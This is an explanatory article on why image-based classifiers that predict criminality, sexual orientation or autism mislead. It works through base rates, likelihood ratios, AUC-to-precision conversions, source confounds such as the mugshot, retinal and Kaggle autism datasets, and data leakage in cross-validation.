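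A high likelihood ratio can mislead people in the same way as a high sensitivity. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this error the prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone hears that a test rarely flags innocent people and concludes that a flagged person is probably guilty. If the outcome is much rarer than a false positive, most flagged people are innocent even when the false-positive rate is tiny.

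Rare things can still be found if the false-positive rate is low enough for the number of people searched. The same paper contrasts mass surveillance with searches of DNA databases, where the number of people searched multiplied by the false-positive rate can be far below one. If a DNA profile matched one unrelated person in a billion, a search of a million people would produce 0.001 false matches on average, so a match would be strong evidence even though only one person in the database could be the source. Wu and Zhang's program would falsely flag about 7,000 people in a crowd of 100,000.

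### How low the false-positive rate has to be

The odds form can also be run backwards, from the precision a user wants to the error rate the program must achieve. A flag is more likely right than wrong when the likelihood ratio is greater than the odds against the outcome. Gelman and colleagues express the condition as a minimum specificity:

specificity > 1 − (base rate × sensitivity) / (1 − base rate)

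At a base rate of 4 percent, a program that identified every gay person would still have to classify roughly 96 percent of straight people correctly for most of the people it flagged as gay to be gay. At a sensitivity of 90 percent, it would have to classify more than 96.25 percent of straight people correctly.

The table applies the condition to rarer outcomes, again at 90 percent sensitivity, and adds the stricter target of nine correct flags in ten.

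| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for 50% precision | False-positive rate for 50% precision | False-positive rate for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.090% | 0.010% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.009% | 0.001% |

Each time the outcome becomes ten times rarer, the program has to make about a tenth as many errors on people without it to keep the same share of its accusations correct. Raising the sensitivity from 90 to 100 percent increases the allowable false-positive rate by only a ninth.

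Existing tools fall well short of the lower rows. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a program that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. At the base rate of 17.3 percent that the paper uses for Broward County, Florida, the formula gives a precision of 47 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, the precision would be about 4 percent. Wu and Zhang's ratio of 12.7 is about three times as high, but most of their program's flags would still be wrong in any population with a base rate below 7.3 percent.

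Showing that a false-positive rate is low enough also requires a large test. If a program produces no false positives among *n* people without the outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09 percent therefore requires more than 3,300 such people and no false positives, but Wu and Zhang had only 1,126 people without the outcome.

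Kim and colleagues reported a perfect score for autism after testing their program on 15 percent of their 958 participants. That is about 144 people, of whom about 72 were not autistic. A program that made no mistakes on 72 people could still have a false-positive rate of 4.2 percent. At a base rate of 3.2 percent, its precision would then be 44 percent, even if it found every autistic child.

### When only the accuracy is known

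Press releases often give a single percentage, such as Hashemi and Hall's 97 percent, without either of the rates needed for Bayes' rule. If a program is right about 97 percent of criminals and 97 percent of everyone else, its precision is 25 percent at a base rate of 1 percent and 63 percent at a base rate of 5 percent.

An accuracy of 97 percent could also come from unevenly divided errors. If half of the test photographs showed criminals and all the errors were on photographs of non-criminals, the sensitivity would be 100 percent and the false-positive rate 6 percent, for a precision of 14 percent at the 1 percent base rate. If all the errors were missed criminals, there would be no false positives and precision would be 100 percent. Assuming equal error rates gives a reasonable first guess, but a reader should ask for the false-positive rate before relying on it.

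### From an AUC to a list of people

For sexual orientation, the published percentages are AUCs. Wang and Kosinski reported 0.81 for men when the program had one photograph of each man and 0.91 when it had five. The *Guardian* wrote that the program could correctly distinguish between gay and straight men 81 percent of the time. The statistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Should there be an app for that?* (2017), called this true but "a fairly misleading summary of accuracy", because the program was given pairs, each with one gay and one straight man.

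Siegel (2019), in Scientific American, calls the practice the accuracy fallacy and accuses researchers who use it of misleading the press, at best through wilful ignorance. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) is milder. It says the original paper is fairly clear about how well the program performed, although the paper describes the AUC "not-quite-accurately" as accuracy. Wang and Kosinski explained the comparison of pairs in their paper, but "accuracy" was still a poor word for the AUC because most readers would assume its usual meaning.

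An AUC covers every threshold at once, so converting it into counts requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The usual one is that the scores of people with and without the outcome follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, with one shifted to the right. The AUC then fixes the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations:

distance = √2 × *z*(AUC)

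Here *z*(AUC) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion of the area equal to the AUC to its left. The √2 comes from comparing two people, since the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone.

For an AUC of 0.81, *z* is 0.88 and the distance is 1.24 standard deviations. To correctly classify 90 percent of straight men, the user has to set the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the straight men's average. This is just above the gay men's average, so 48 percent of gay men score high enough to be flagged. Among 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay, the program would flag 34 gay men and 93 straight men, and its precision would be 27 percent.

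Even in a test with equal numbers of gay and straight men, the program's best threshold would, under the same assumption, classify 73 percent of them correctly, not 81 percent. With an AUC of 0.91, it would classify 83 percent correctly.

We can check the normal-curve assumption against Kosinski and Wang's example of 1,000 men. The curves give almost the same number of gay men near the top of the list as the example does. They also give an estimate for a single photograph, which the example does not cover.

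| Men flagged, from the top of the list | Gay men, as Kosinski and Wang report (AUC 0.91) | Gay men, from normal curves (AUC 0.91) | Gay men, from normal curves (AUC 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| 100 | 47 | 44 | 30 |

Most of the top 30 are gay when the program uses five photographs of each man, but slightly more than half are straight when it uses only one. Someone who has only a passport picture or a frame from a security camera should use the last column, and even those figures hold only if the program works as well on such pictures as it did on dating profiles.

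The same conversion gives the AUC needed for screening. Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, considers a test good if it detects 80 percent of cases at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which requires an AUC of 0.96. The typical genetic score has an AUC of 0.62 and detects 11 percent of cases at that rate. The next table adds the two values for men's faces and gives the precision at three base rates, all with a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

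| AUC | Sensitivity | Precision, base rate 7% | Precision, base rate 1% | Precision, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 11% | 14% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.81 | 34% | 34% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.91 | 60% | 47% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 55% | 14% | 1.6% |

Raising the AUC from 0.81 to 0.96 would be a great technical achievement, and at a base rate of 1 percent it would roughly double the precision. A drop in the base rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the precision by about 90 percent.

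The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reached the same conclusion about lie detectors, using the same pair of curves. In laboratory studies, polygraph tests had a median AUC of 0.86, between the two values for men's faces. The council calculated how a test with an AUC of 0.90, which it thought polygraphs were unlikely to reach in practice, would perform on two groups of 10,000 people. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83 to 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. In a group of government employees that included 10 spies, 95 to 99.5 percent of those who failed would be innocent. With the threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the test would wrongly accuse about 200 employees for each spy it caught.

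The council warned readers not to take these numbers literally, because it had chosen the curves for their simplicity. It judged, however, that other plausible curves would give results of the same order of magnitude. It also concluded that a test that works well enough on suspects may be useless for screening a workforce, so evidence from the first setting can't justify using it in the second. This lesson also applies to predictions from faces.

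### The objection that calling everyone straight is more accurate

Several critics answered the sexual orientation study with a simpler calculation. Gelman wrote in his blog post *God, goons, and gays* (2017) that he could get 97 percent accuracy "by just guessing Straight for everybody". He added that this would not work in the study itself, where about half of the people were gay. Lumley made a similar point about the 81 percent.

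Kosinski and Wang accept the objection and reply that it only shows that accuracy is a poor measure. They concede more than they need to, because they compare their AUC of 91 percent with the 93 percent accuracy of calling everyone straight. In their example of 1,000 men, the program's accuracy is slightly above 93 percent when it flags the top 30 and slightly below when it flags the top 100. With a single photograph, the best possible accuracy under the normal curves is 93.2 percent, barely better than calling everyone straight.

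Their main argument doesn't depend on this mistake. They use a textbook example of a disease that affects 1 percent of people and a test that correctly classifies 99 percent of the sick and 99 percent of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 99 who are healthy. It makes 100 errors, as many as a doctor who tells everyone they are well. The two are therefore equally accurate, even though the test flags 198 people, half of whom are sick, and the doctor flags no one.

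The reply therefore shows that a classifier can be valuable, or dangerous, even if it is no more accurate than a program that flags nobody. It also supports the claim that the photographs contained some information about the labels. Howard (2017), a data scientist who called it "quite misleading" to describe an AUC as "accuracy", agreed that the model was much better than random. A government that persecutes gay people and doesn't care whom else it harms may well find a list on which 47 of 100 men are gay good enough to use, so the warning about privacy is still valid.

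A large gain over chance doesn't show whether a particular flag is correct. The probability that it is correct equals the gain multiplied by the base rate. Kosinski and Wang's gain for the top 100 is nearly sevenfold. Wu and Zhang's program has a larger gain, twelvefold, which raises the share of criminals from a base rate of 0.36 percent to 4.39 percent among the men it flags. The other 96 percent of those men are innocent.

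Kosinski and Wang's comparison of the classifier with medical tests is misleading for the same reason. They call its performance similar to that of mammograms (85 percent) and diagnostic tools for Parkinson's disease (90 percent). But a woman with a suspicious mammogram has further scans and perhaps a biopsy, which correct most false positives before anyone treats her for cancer. No such follow-up test exists for sexual orientation.

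Critics have overstated their case too. Gelman and colleagues write that nothing in the study's results suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. But with five photographs per man and only the top 30 flagged, 23 of the 30 are gay. At the 4 percent base rate that Gelman and colleagues assume, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would still give a precision of about 65 percent, although the program would miss two thirds of gay men. Their statement does hold at that base rate with one photograph, where precision is below half for all three list lengths in the table. Siegel is more careful and says that the program would be wrong more than half of the time if it were tuned to find two thirds of gay men, which matches the 47 in the top 100.

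These figures are all converted from results that Wang and Kosinski obtained on a sample with about equal numbers of gay and straight people. For studies with human judges, Gelman and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to repeat the experiment with photographs of a group in which only 4 percent are gay, or of heterosexuals only, so that anyone flagged as gay would be a false positive. The same test would work for programs.

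## Check whether the two classes of images came from different sources

Researchers measure the sensitivity and false-positive rate used in Bayes' rule on a collection of photographs. If the photographs of people with the outcome came from one place and the rest from another, the program may have learned to tell the two places apart. A source confound is a difference in how researchers made or collected the two classes of images, which a program can learn in place of the outcome. Both criminality studies and a widely used collection of autistic children's faces have a source confound. One may also explain the perfect score for detecting autism from retinal photographs.

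### Why a random test set does not reveal the problem

Bowyer and colleagues give a trivial example in which all the criminals in a collection wear black hats and everyone else wears a white one. A program could score 100 percent by learning the colour of the hats, without being able to recognise a criminal. Real differences are usually harder to see. Cameras leave faint patterns of noise, file formats discard different details, and people may pose differently for an identity card and for a company website. Training rewards any feature that separates the two classes, whether or not it relates to crime.

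Suppose researchers collect 1,000 photographs of criminals from the police and 1,000 of other men from the web. A scanner has left a faint speckle on 95 percent of the police photographs, and 5 percent of the web photographs have a similar one. A program that detects only the speckle has a sensitivity of 95 percent, a false-positive rate of 5 percent and an accuracy of 95 percent. The researchers then test it on 400 photographs that they set aside at random, 200 from each source. About 190 of the police photographs and 10 of the web photographs have the speckle, so the accuracy is again 95 percent.

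The test can't reveal the problem because in this collection a photograph's source determines its label. A program that recognizes the source will get the label right however the researchers divide the collection. Ten-fold cross-validation or more photographs from the same two places would only make the estimate of the same accuracy more precise.

The error appears when the police run the program on 100,000 men filmed by a single camera. If that camera's pictures set off the speckle detector 60 percent of the time, the program flags 60 percent of the criminals and 60 percent of everyone else. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 in the test to 1, so the program does no better than picking men at random. At Wu and Zhang's base rate of 0.36 percent, it would produce 216 correct flags and 59,784 incorrect ones.

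Researchers in computer vision have known about this problem for years. Bowyer and colleagues cite Torralba and Efros, who showed that standard classifiers could tell which collection a picture belonged to with surprisingly high accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a case from kinship research, where programs try to judge from two faces whether the people are parent and child. A popular test collection had 250 related pairs for each of four relationships, such as father and daughter, and its makers had cropped both faces in each pair from the same photograph. Lopez and colleagues ignored the faces and compared only the colouring of the two images. Their method beat several published algorithms, and they strongly recommended that researchers stop using the collection for this purpose.

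### The mugshot study

Hashemi and Hall reported 97 percent accuracy using 5,000 pictures labelled "criminal" and 5,000 labelled "non-criminal". They took the "criminal" pictures from a mugshot archive of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the "non-criminal" ones from five unrelated collections of faces. They cropped the mugshots to the face, selected front views, converted the colour pictures to grey and resized everything to 128 by 128 pixels. After this processing, the two classes looked much alike, but Bowyer and colleagues found several differences that matched the labels exactly.

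| | "Criminal" | "Non-criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One NIST archive | Five other collections |
| What the camera photographed | Printed mugshots | Living people |
| Camera | One model, a Kodak MegaPixel1 | Various |
| File format | PNG, which keeps every detail | JPG, which discards some |
| Colour | Grey when Hashemi and Hall obtained them | Colour, which Hashemi and Hall converted to grey |

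A program might be able to tell the two classes apart from differences between cameras alone. Each camera leaves a characteristic pattern of noise in its pictures, which forensic analysts use to identify the camera that took a photograph, sometimes with the same type of neural network that Hashemi and Hall used. The classes also had different proportions of women, who made up 4 percent of the "criminals" and 25 percent of the others. A program that labeled every man a criminal and every woman innocent would therefore be right 61 percent of the time.

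Hashemi and Hall noticed that the mugshots came from a different source from the other images. They wrote that differences such as camera, lighting and distance were negligible in most cases but "might have slightly contributed" to the result, and that it would be too ambitious to claim that the accuracy generalises easily. Bowyer and colleagues think it far more likely that these differences are all the program used. The 97 percent accuracy doesn't show who is right, because a program that had learned only to tell the sources apart could have scored just as well.

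Bowyer and colleagues showed that a program can reach such a figure using little information about faces. They took 1,721 front views from the NIST archive and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of ordinary photographs of people. They described each image by the directions of the edges in small patches. They then used 60 percent of the images to train a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that finds a boundary between two groups. It classified the other 40 percent with 95.86 percent accuracy.

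The researchers then gave the same program 689 faces from a third collection, called FERET, which they expected to include almost no convicted criminals. It labelled 63 percent of them (about 434 people) criminal. In the first test, it made too few errors overall to have mislabelled more than about 8 percent of the ordinary faces. The program could only classify a picture by whether it looked more like the mugshots or the other pictures, and the FERET pictures probably looked more like the mugshots, for example in their lighting or poses.

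The experiment shows that a difference in source is enough to produce a score close to 97 percent. It does not show what Hashemi and Hall's network learned, because Bowyer and colleagues used a simpler program and a different set of "non-criminal" faces. Hashemi and Hall could have run the same check on a third collection in a few hours.

Studies of human judges can have the same flaw. Valla and colleagues at Cornell University found that people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals, but they had mixed mugshots of arrested people with photographs of students on campus. When a later Cornell study used photographs from a single source, accuracy was low, although still above chance, and the researchers concluded that things other than the face probably strongly influenced people's decisions.

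### Wu and Zhang's defences

Wu and Zhang took more care over their photographs, using ordinary government ID portraits of criminals instead of mugshots. They had 330 pictures of wanted suspects and 400 from a city police department. Most of the other men's pictures were portraits that organisations such as real estate companies and law firms had taken for their websites. But the label still matches the source exactly, because every criminal's picture came from the authorities and every other picture came from the web.

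Their first defence is that accuracy fell to 48 percent when the labels were assigned at random. They repeated this check on three more sets of 1,500 photographs, one of Chinese women and two of white men and women, and no classifier found more than 53 percent of the randomly chosen "positives". They conclude that the better performance with the real labels "can only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two sets of photographs. That is correct, but the sets could be separable because they came from different sources. The check can't test for this confounding, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the source as well as with crime. A program that had learned only the source would also fall to chance.

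Their second defence addresses differences between cameras. They removed the background, leaving the face and upper neck, converted the pictures to grey, gave them all the same distribution of light and dark, and smoothed them to remove traces of compression. They then added random noise to mask any remaining camera signature and repeated the experiment. The table gives the accuracy at each noise level. For comparison, labelling every man a non-criminal would be 61 percent accurate.

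| Classifier | No added noise | Light noise | Visible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, using pixels | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| Support vector machine, using all features | 89.0% | 81.0% | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine, using landmarks | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression, using landmarks | 83.7% | 80.2% | 77.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, using landmarks | 79.2% | 78.0% | 76.8% |

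The last three rows are Wu and Zhang's best evidence. These classifiers used only landmarks, which are the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. They did not use the fine texture where a camera leaves traces, and they were still right about 80 percent of the time, so camera noise can't explain the whole result. It may explain part of the result, since the neural network's accuracy fell by nearly 13 percentage points when the noise became visible, but visible noise would also have hidden fine details of the face.

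The positions of facial landmarks depend on a person's expression. Wu and Zhang found that the criminals had, on average, a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and slightly less space between the eyes. Critics suggested that the men on the websites were smiling a little, which would produce the first two differences because a faint smile flattens the upper lip and draws the corners of the mouth apart. The third difference is harder to explain by a smile, but it was also the smallest, at about 6 percent.

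Wu and Zhang reply that they controlled for obvious expressions such as smiles, though not for faint ones. They showed composite faces from the two groups to Chinese students and colleagues, who saw no smiles even when asked to look for them. The non-criminals only seemed "somewhat more relaxed" to these viewers. That difference largely supports the objection, because a man posing for his law firm's website may well look more relaxed than one posing for an identity card, and a program can learn the difference even if people don't see a smile.

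Critics also noticed that some men in the published examples wore white-collared shirts and others did not. Wu and Zhang answer that they trained only on cropped faces, which removes the shirts. But they admit that they could not control for socioeconomic status, and the shirts were a possible sign of it. The non-criminals included doctors, lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees. Collecting one class from professional websites and the other from the police would produce a gap in status even if crime had no connection with the face.

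They nearly tested the classifiers on a third source of images. They took four casual photographs of each of ten male students, in different surroundings, and report that the classifiers gave consistent results more than 83 percent of the time. But they do not report how many of the students the classifiers called criminals, the number this test needed. If the difference in sources accounts for part of the 89.51 percent accuracy, even their calculation that 4.39 percent of flagged men would be criminals is too high.

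### A perfect score from the retina

In the retinal study, the difference in where the images came from is less obvious. Kim and colleagues used retinal photographs of 479 autistic children and adolescents and 479 others, all from a single hospital in Seoul. The groups had the same average age, 7.8 years, and the same share of boys, 82 percent. But the researchers recruited the autistic participants through the psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The other group's photographs came from the ophthalmology department's archive and were taken between December 2007 and February 2023.

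Most of the archive pictures had panels at the top and bottom with details such as the patient's age and the examination date. A program could have separated the groups by these panels alone, so Kim and colleagues cut 10 percent off the top and bottom of every image. Cropping does not remove differences in colour, brightness, focus or compression, which affect the whole picture.

To find out what the program relied on, the researchers blacked out each image in steps of 5 percent, starting with the areas that mattered least to its decision. The AUC did not fall notably even when 95 percent of the image was blacked out. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, mattered most.

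Kim and colleagues' biological explanation is that the program needs only the optic disc because that is where the difference is. The retina develops from the same tissue as the brain, and earlier studies had found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in the retinas of autistic people. The thickness of that layer is related to the size of the optic disc. Mice with mutations in genes linked to autism also have unusual retinas.

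A source confound would give the same result, because a small patch of a photograph can have the same colour balance and sharpness as the whole. The erasing test can't distinguish between these explanations because it always keeps the disc. Blacking out the disc and keeping the rest would be more informative, since an AUC that stayed at 1.00 would cast serious doubt on the biological explanation.

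Kim and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish more severe from less severe autism, which did far worse. With severity scores from a trained examiner, the AUC was 0.74, and the program needed 70 percent of the image to reach even 0.70. With scores from a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in, the AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance. All the people in these comparisons were autistic and came from the same recruitment, so differences between departments could not have helped the programs tell them apart.

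We would expect this pattern from a source confound, but it does not prove there was one. Severity is a matter of degree and may be harder to detect in the images than autism itself. The severity programs were also trained on fewer pictures, 305 for the examiner's scores and 556 for the questionnaire, compared with 1,890 for autism. Kim and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire is a less accurate measure of severity, which could explain why its result was worse.

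The perfect score is a reason for doubt, apart from the small number of people in the test. Doctors sometimes misdiagnose autism or miss it. If 2 percent of the labels in each group were wrong at random, even a program that classified every person correctly would have a measured AUC of only 0.98. A program that detected the source of each picture could still score 1.0, because every picture with a given label came from the same department, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

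Kim and colleagues list as a limitation that all the data came from one hospital, but they argue that this helped to control for variation in how people take retinal photographs. Using one hospital does remove differences between hospitals. It would control for variation within the hospital only if both departments had used the same cameras and settings throughout the fifteen years of the archive.

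To test whether the program would be less certain about unfamiliar images, the researchers ran it on 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection, and its certainty fell. They had first removed the collection's 38 photographs of healthy eyes, which they could have used for a small additional check. If the program had classified most of them as coming from autistic people, that would have been strong evidence of a confound.

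Later work has addressed related questions but has not repeated the comparison on photographs from a common source. Smithsonian magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an A.I. Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD* describes a program by Edward Kang, who won second place in a national science competition in 2026. The program sorts retinal images into autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and neither, with about 89 percent accuracy. Kang says that separating autistic people from others "is not very difficult" because studies have already come close to 100 percent, which assumes that the earlier scores are valid. In the same article, Paul Lipkin, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins, cautions that any retinal differences may reflect neurological conditions in general.

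Montazeri, Liu and Emami-Naeini (2025), in *Retinal Structures in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, chose both autistic adults and matched controls from the UK Biobank and measured nine layers of the retina on scans. Using one source for both groups is a better way to study whether the retina differs in autism, but measuring layers does not test whether a program can diagnose autism from a photograph.

### Children's faces from autism websites

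A dataset used to study autism from faces is a clearer case. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing machine-learning data. He labelled half of the children autistic and half not. He had downloaded pictures from "websites devoted to the subject of autism", according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. Tim Kersjes, a head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, says in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* that the pictures of the other children came from across the internet. The labels in this dataset therefore correspond to the kind of website each picture came from.

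Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that the way he had made the collection was "absolute bonkers". Nobody knows who the children are, so nobody can confirm whether any of them is autistic. She added that the angles, lighting and expressions vary so much that a real facial difference would be hard to find. This makes a high score on these pictures more suspicious, because random variation lowers accuracy. A program that does well anyway is probably detecting some other systematic difference between the two classes, such as the kind of picture that people choose for an autism website.

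Springer Nature began retracting papers based on the collection in November 2025. It planned 38 retractions, including conference papers and book chapters, and decided to remove the text of all but one. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the collection, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Medical Brief later reported that Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions, that the IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and that Elsevier and PLOS had retracted others. Dozens of papers from other publications remained.

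Springer Nature said it retracted the work because the data were unreliable and Piosenka had collected the pictures without ethical approval or consent. It did not test whether the programs had learned the source, so the retractions don't prove that they had. Piosenka had earlier told a critic on Kaggle that all the images were public, and asked how anyone could be more ethical than by trying to foster early detection of autism. He did not say in that reply whether the labels were correct.

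After Kaggle took the collection down, Piosenka moved it to Google Drive and other users uploaded copies. One copy had grown to 3,374 images, according to *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a scathing blog post about papers built on such data. In April 2026 the journal *Heliyon* issued an expression of concern about a paper that had used the enlarged copy. The paper's authors told the journal they had not known of the problems. Anyone judging a paper on autism and faces should therefore find out where its pictures came from, because the collection's name may not reveal it.

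Smut Clyde describes a similar collection of 1,024 "stroke faces" from Google Images. It includes many pictures from a plastic surgeon's before-and-after pages, along with celebrities, a crying infant and drawings. More than a dozen papers since 2023 claim to predict blood type from fingerprints, but Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the papers' images seem never to have included information on blood type. If so, a program that scored well on them must have learned something other than blood type.

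None of this rules out a link between autism and facial features. The face and brain of a fetus develop at about the same time, so some researchers have looked for one. Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that such work needs a large, tightly controlled set of images, taken with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis.

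### Checks for a source confound

The best protection is to photograph both classes in the same way, with the same cameras, in the same places and over the same period. If researchers have not done this, several checks can show how much the source might matter. Most are easy for anyone who has the program and its images.

| Check | What to do | Result that suggests a confound |
|---|---|---|
| Source alone | Work out how accurate a program would be if it knew only each picture's source | Close to the reported accuracy |
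| Background only | Remove the face and train on what is left | Well above chance |
| Masking | Black out the area that is supposed to carry the signal | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Same label, two sources | Train a program to separate two sources within one class | Well above chance |
| Neutral set | Run the program on people without the outcome from a third source | Far more flags than the test's false-positive rate predicts |
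| Matched pairs | Compare two very similar people, one with the outcome and one without | Accuracy falls to about 50 percent |

The first check, which needs only the description of the data, is to calculate the accuracy a classifier could reach by recognizing each picture's source and guessing the more common class there. This is the number of pictures in the larger class from each source, added up across sources and divided by the total number of pictures. For both criminality studies the result is 100 percent, so differences between sources could explain their reported accuracies of 97 and 89.51 percent without any link between crime and the face.

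A high score from the background or from a heavily masked image shows that a program can classify the images without the supposed signal. A low score does not rule out a difference between sources, because a camera's signature or a difference in expression may be present only in the face. Wu and Zhang had already removed the background, so testing it would have revealed little about their final images. They could instead have trained a program to separate the 330 pictures of wanted suspects from the 400 that the city police supplied. Both groups are labelled "criminal", so success would have suggested that the source affects the images, unless the two groups of men differed in some other way, such as the region they came from.

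Wu and Zhang's program had a false-positive rate of 7 percent, so it should flag about 70 of the 1,000 law-abiding men in a neutral set from a new source. If it flagged several hundred, as Bowyer and colleagues' program would have done, the 7 percent rate would be useless for estimating false accusations. A result near 70 would be reassuring about false positives but would not show that the program can find criminals.

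For researchers who still believe that faces reveal criminality, Bowyer and colleagues suggest two more convincing designs. One uses pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. The other compares a person who has a record with the most similar-looking person who has none in the same group photograph, such as a picture of a sports team. The group photograph ensures that both faces have the same camera and lighting. With twins, the confound would return if one picture were a mugshot and the other a holiday snapshot. The number of pairs also matters, because a program that guesses will get between 40 and 60 of 100 pairs right about 95 percent of the time.

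Researchers can spoil even a good design by repeatedly adjusting the program until it does well on the test images. Bowyer and colleagues recommend that someone else hold those images and limit how many times anyone may submit a program.

Using one source for both classes removes the largest differences but not all of them. Gay and straight users of the same dating website may still differ in how they groom themselves and pose.

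Bowyer and colleagues also propose that journals reject any paper that claims to predict labels from images if the pictures for different labels come entirely from different sources. This rule would have stopped both criminality papers and those that used Piosenka's original collection. It would have stopped the retinal study only if the editor counted two departments of one hospital as two sources. A paper could also satisfy the rule without solving the problem. If 90 percent of the criminals' pictures came from the police and the rest from the web, and the reverse were true for the non-criminals, the paper would pass, but a program that recognised only the source would still be 90 percent accurate.

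## Test on people and places the model has not seen

In their study of sexual orientation, Wang and Kosinski took both gay and straight users from one dating website, which avoids the source confound that undermines the criminality papers. Their accuracy figures could still depend on that website, on the white Americans who used it, or on how people chose their profile pictures at the time. To find out, researchers have to test a program on a held-out population, meaning people from a place, period or source not used in training.

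### Five ways to divide the data

Tests differ in how much the photographs set aside still have in common with the ones used for training.

| What researchers keep apart | Errors the test can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Memorising single pictures | Recognising a person from another picture |
| People | Recognising people instead of the outcome | Cameras, poses and habits typical of the collection |
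| Sources, such as two websites | Reliance on the quirks of one source | Quirks common to both, such as people choosing their own pictures |
| Places, such as two countries | Differences in population, equipment and custom | Changes over time |
| Periods | Changes in fashion, cameras and the way people get their labels | Anything that stayed the same, including local quirks |

The rows run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, though pictures posted a year later on the same website may be an easier test than pictures from another country. Kim and colleagues split retinal photographs from one hospital by participant, so their perfect score for autism belongs in the second row.

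Both the people with the outcome and the people without it have to come from the new source, place or period. If only one group does, the test confounds the outcome with the source.

### When one person is on both sides

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training. With photographs, it usually happens when researchers split the collection by picture, so that pictures of the same person end up in both the training and test sets.

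Suppose 1,000 people each supply two photographs, and half of the people have the outcome. The researchers split the 2,000 photographs at random into ten equal parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. For about 90 percent of the test photographs, the other picture of the same person is in the training set. If the program recognises the person in 80 percent of those cases and repeats the label from training, it gets 72 percent of the test photographs right. Guessing on the remaining 28 percent brings its accuracy to 86 percent, although it has learned nothing about the outcome. With five photographs per person, nearly every test photograph has another of the same person in the training set, and the same recognition rate gives 90 percent. Keeping all of each person's photographs in the same part would reduce the accuracy to 50 percent in both cases.

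Wang and Kosinski's face-recognition software makes this error especially likely because it gives similar numbers to two pictures of the same person. It therefore matters that they divided their data by user, so that no one's pictures were used for both training and testing. A simple classifier also limits the error's effect, since a formula with a few hundred weights can't memorise thousands of people.

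Splitting the data by user account can still put the same person in both the training and test sets if they have two accounts, or profiles on two websites in the same collection.

### The dating-website study

Wang and Kosinski analysed 35,326 photographs of 14,776 users, half of them gay. They converted each face into a set of numbers using VGGFace, a face-recognition network already trained on about a million pictures of 2,622 celebrities. They then condensed these numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability, separately for men and women. They tested the models with 20-fold cross-validation, splitting the data by user so that nobody appeared in both the training and test data for the same fold.

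| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Three photographs | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Positions of facial landmarks only, five photographs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The AUC of 0.91 for men comes from only 219 gay and 327 heterosexual users, because few users had five usable pictures. The study included 3,947 gay men, so the figure describes about one in eighteen of them. The main concern is that men who post five clear pictures of their faces may differ from men who post one, for instance in how carefully they present themselves. Chance variation is a smaller concern, because a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a range of about 0.88 to 0.94 for groups of this size.

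Averaging several pictures reduces the effect of a single odd expression or bad light and leaves whatever is constant. The improvement with more photographs could therefore come from facial features, such as the shape of a man's jaw, or from other things that stay the same, such as glasses he wears in every picture.

### The test on Facebook pictures

Cross-validation by user can't show whether the program works outside the dating website. Kosinski and Wang acknowledge that relying on the site is a serious limitation. To address it, they test the program on Facebook profile pictures, report comparable accuracy, and conclude that the dating pictures were not especially revealing.

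The Facebook pictures showed openly gay men. Testing the program on them can show whether it still gives gay men high scores, but measuring its false-positive rate on Facebook requires pictures of straight Facebook users. If something about Facebook pictures raised everyone's score, the program would still give the gay men high scores, but it would flag far more straight men than before. The sample also excludes men who conceal their orientation, who have the most to lose from being identified.

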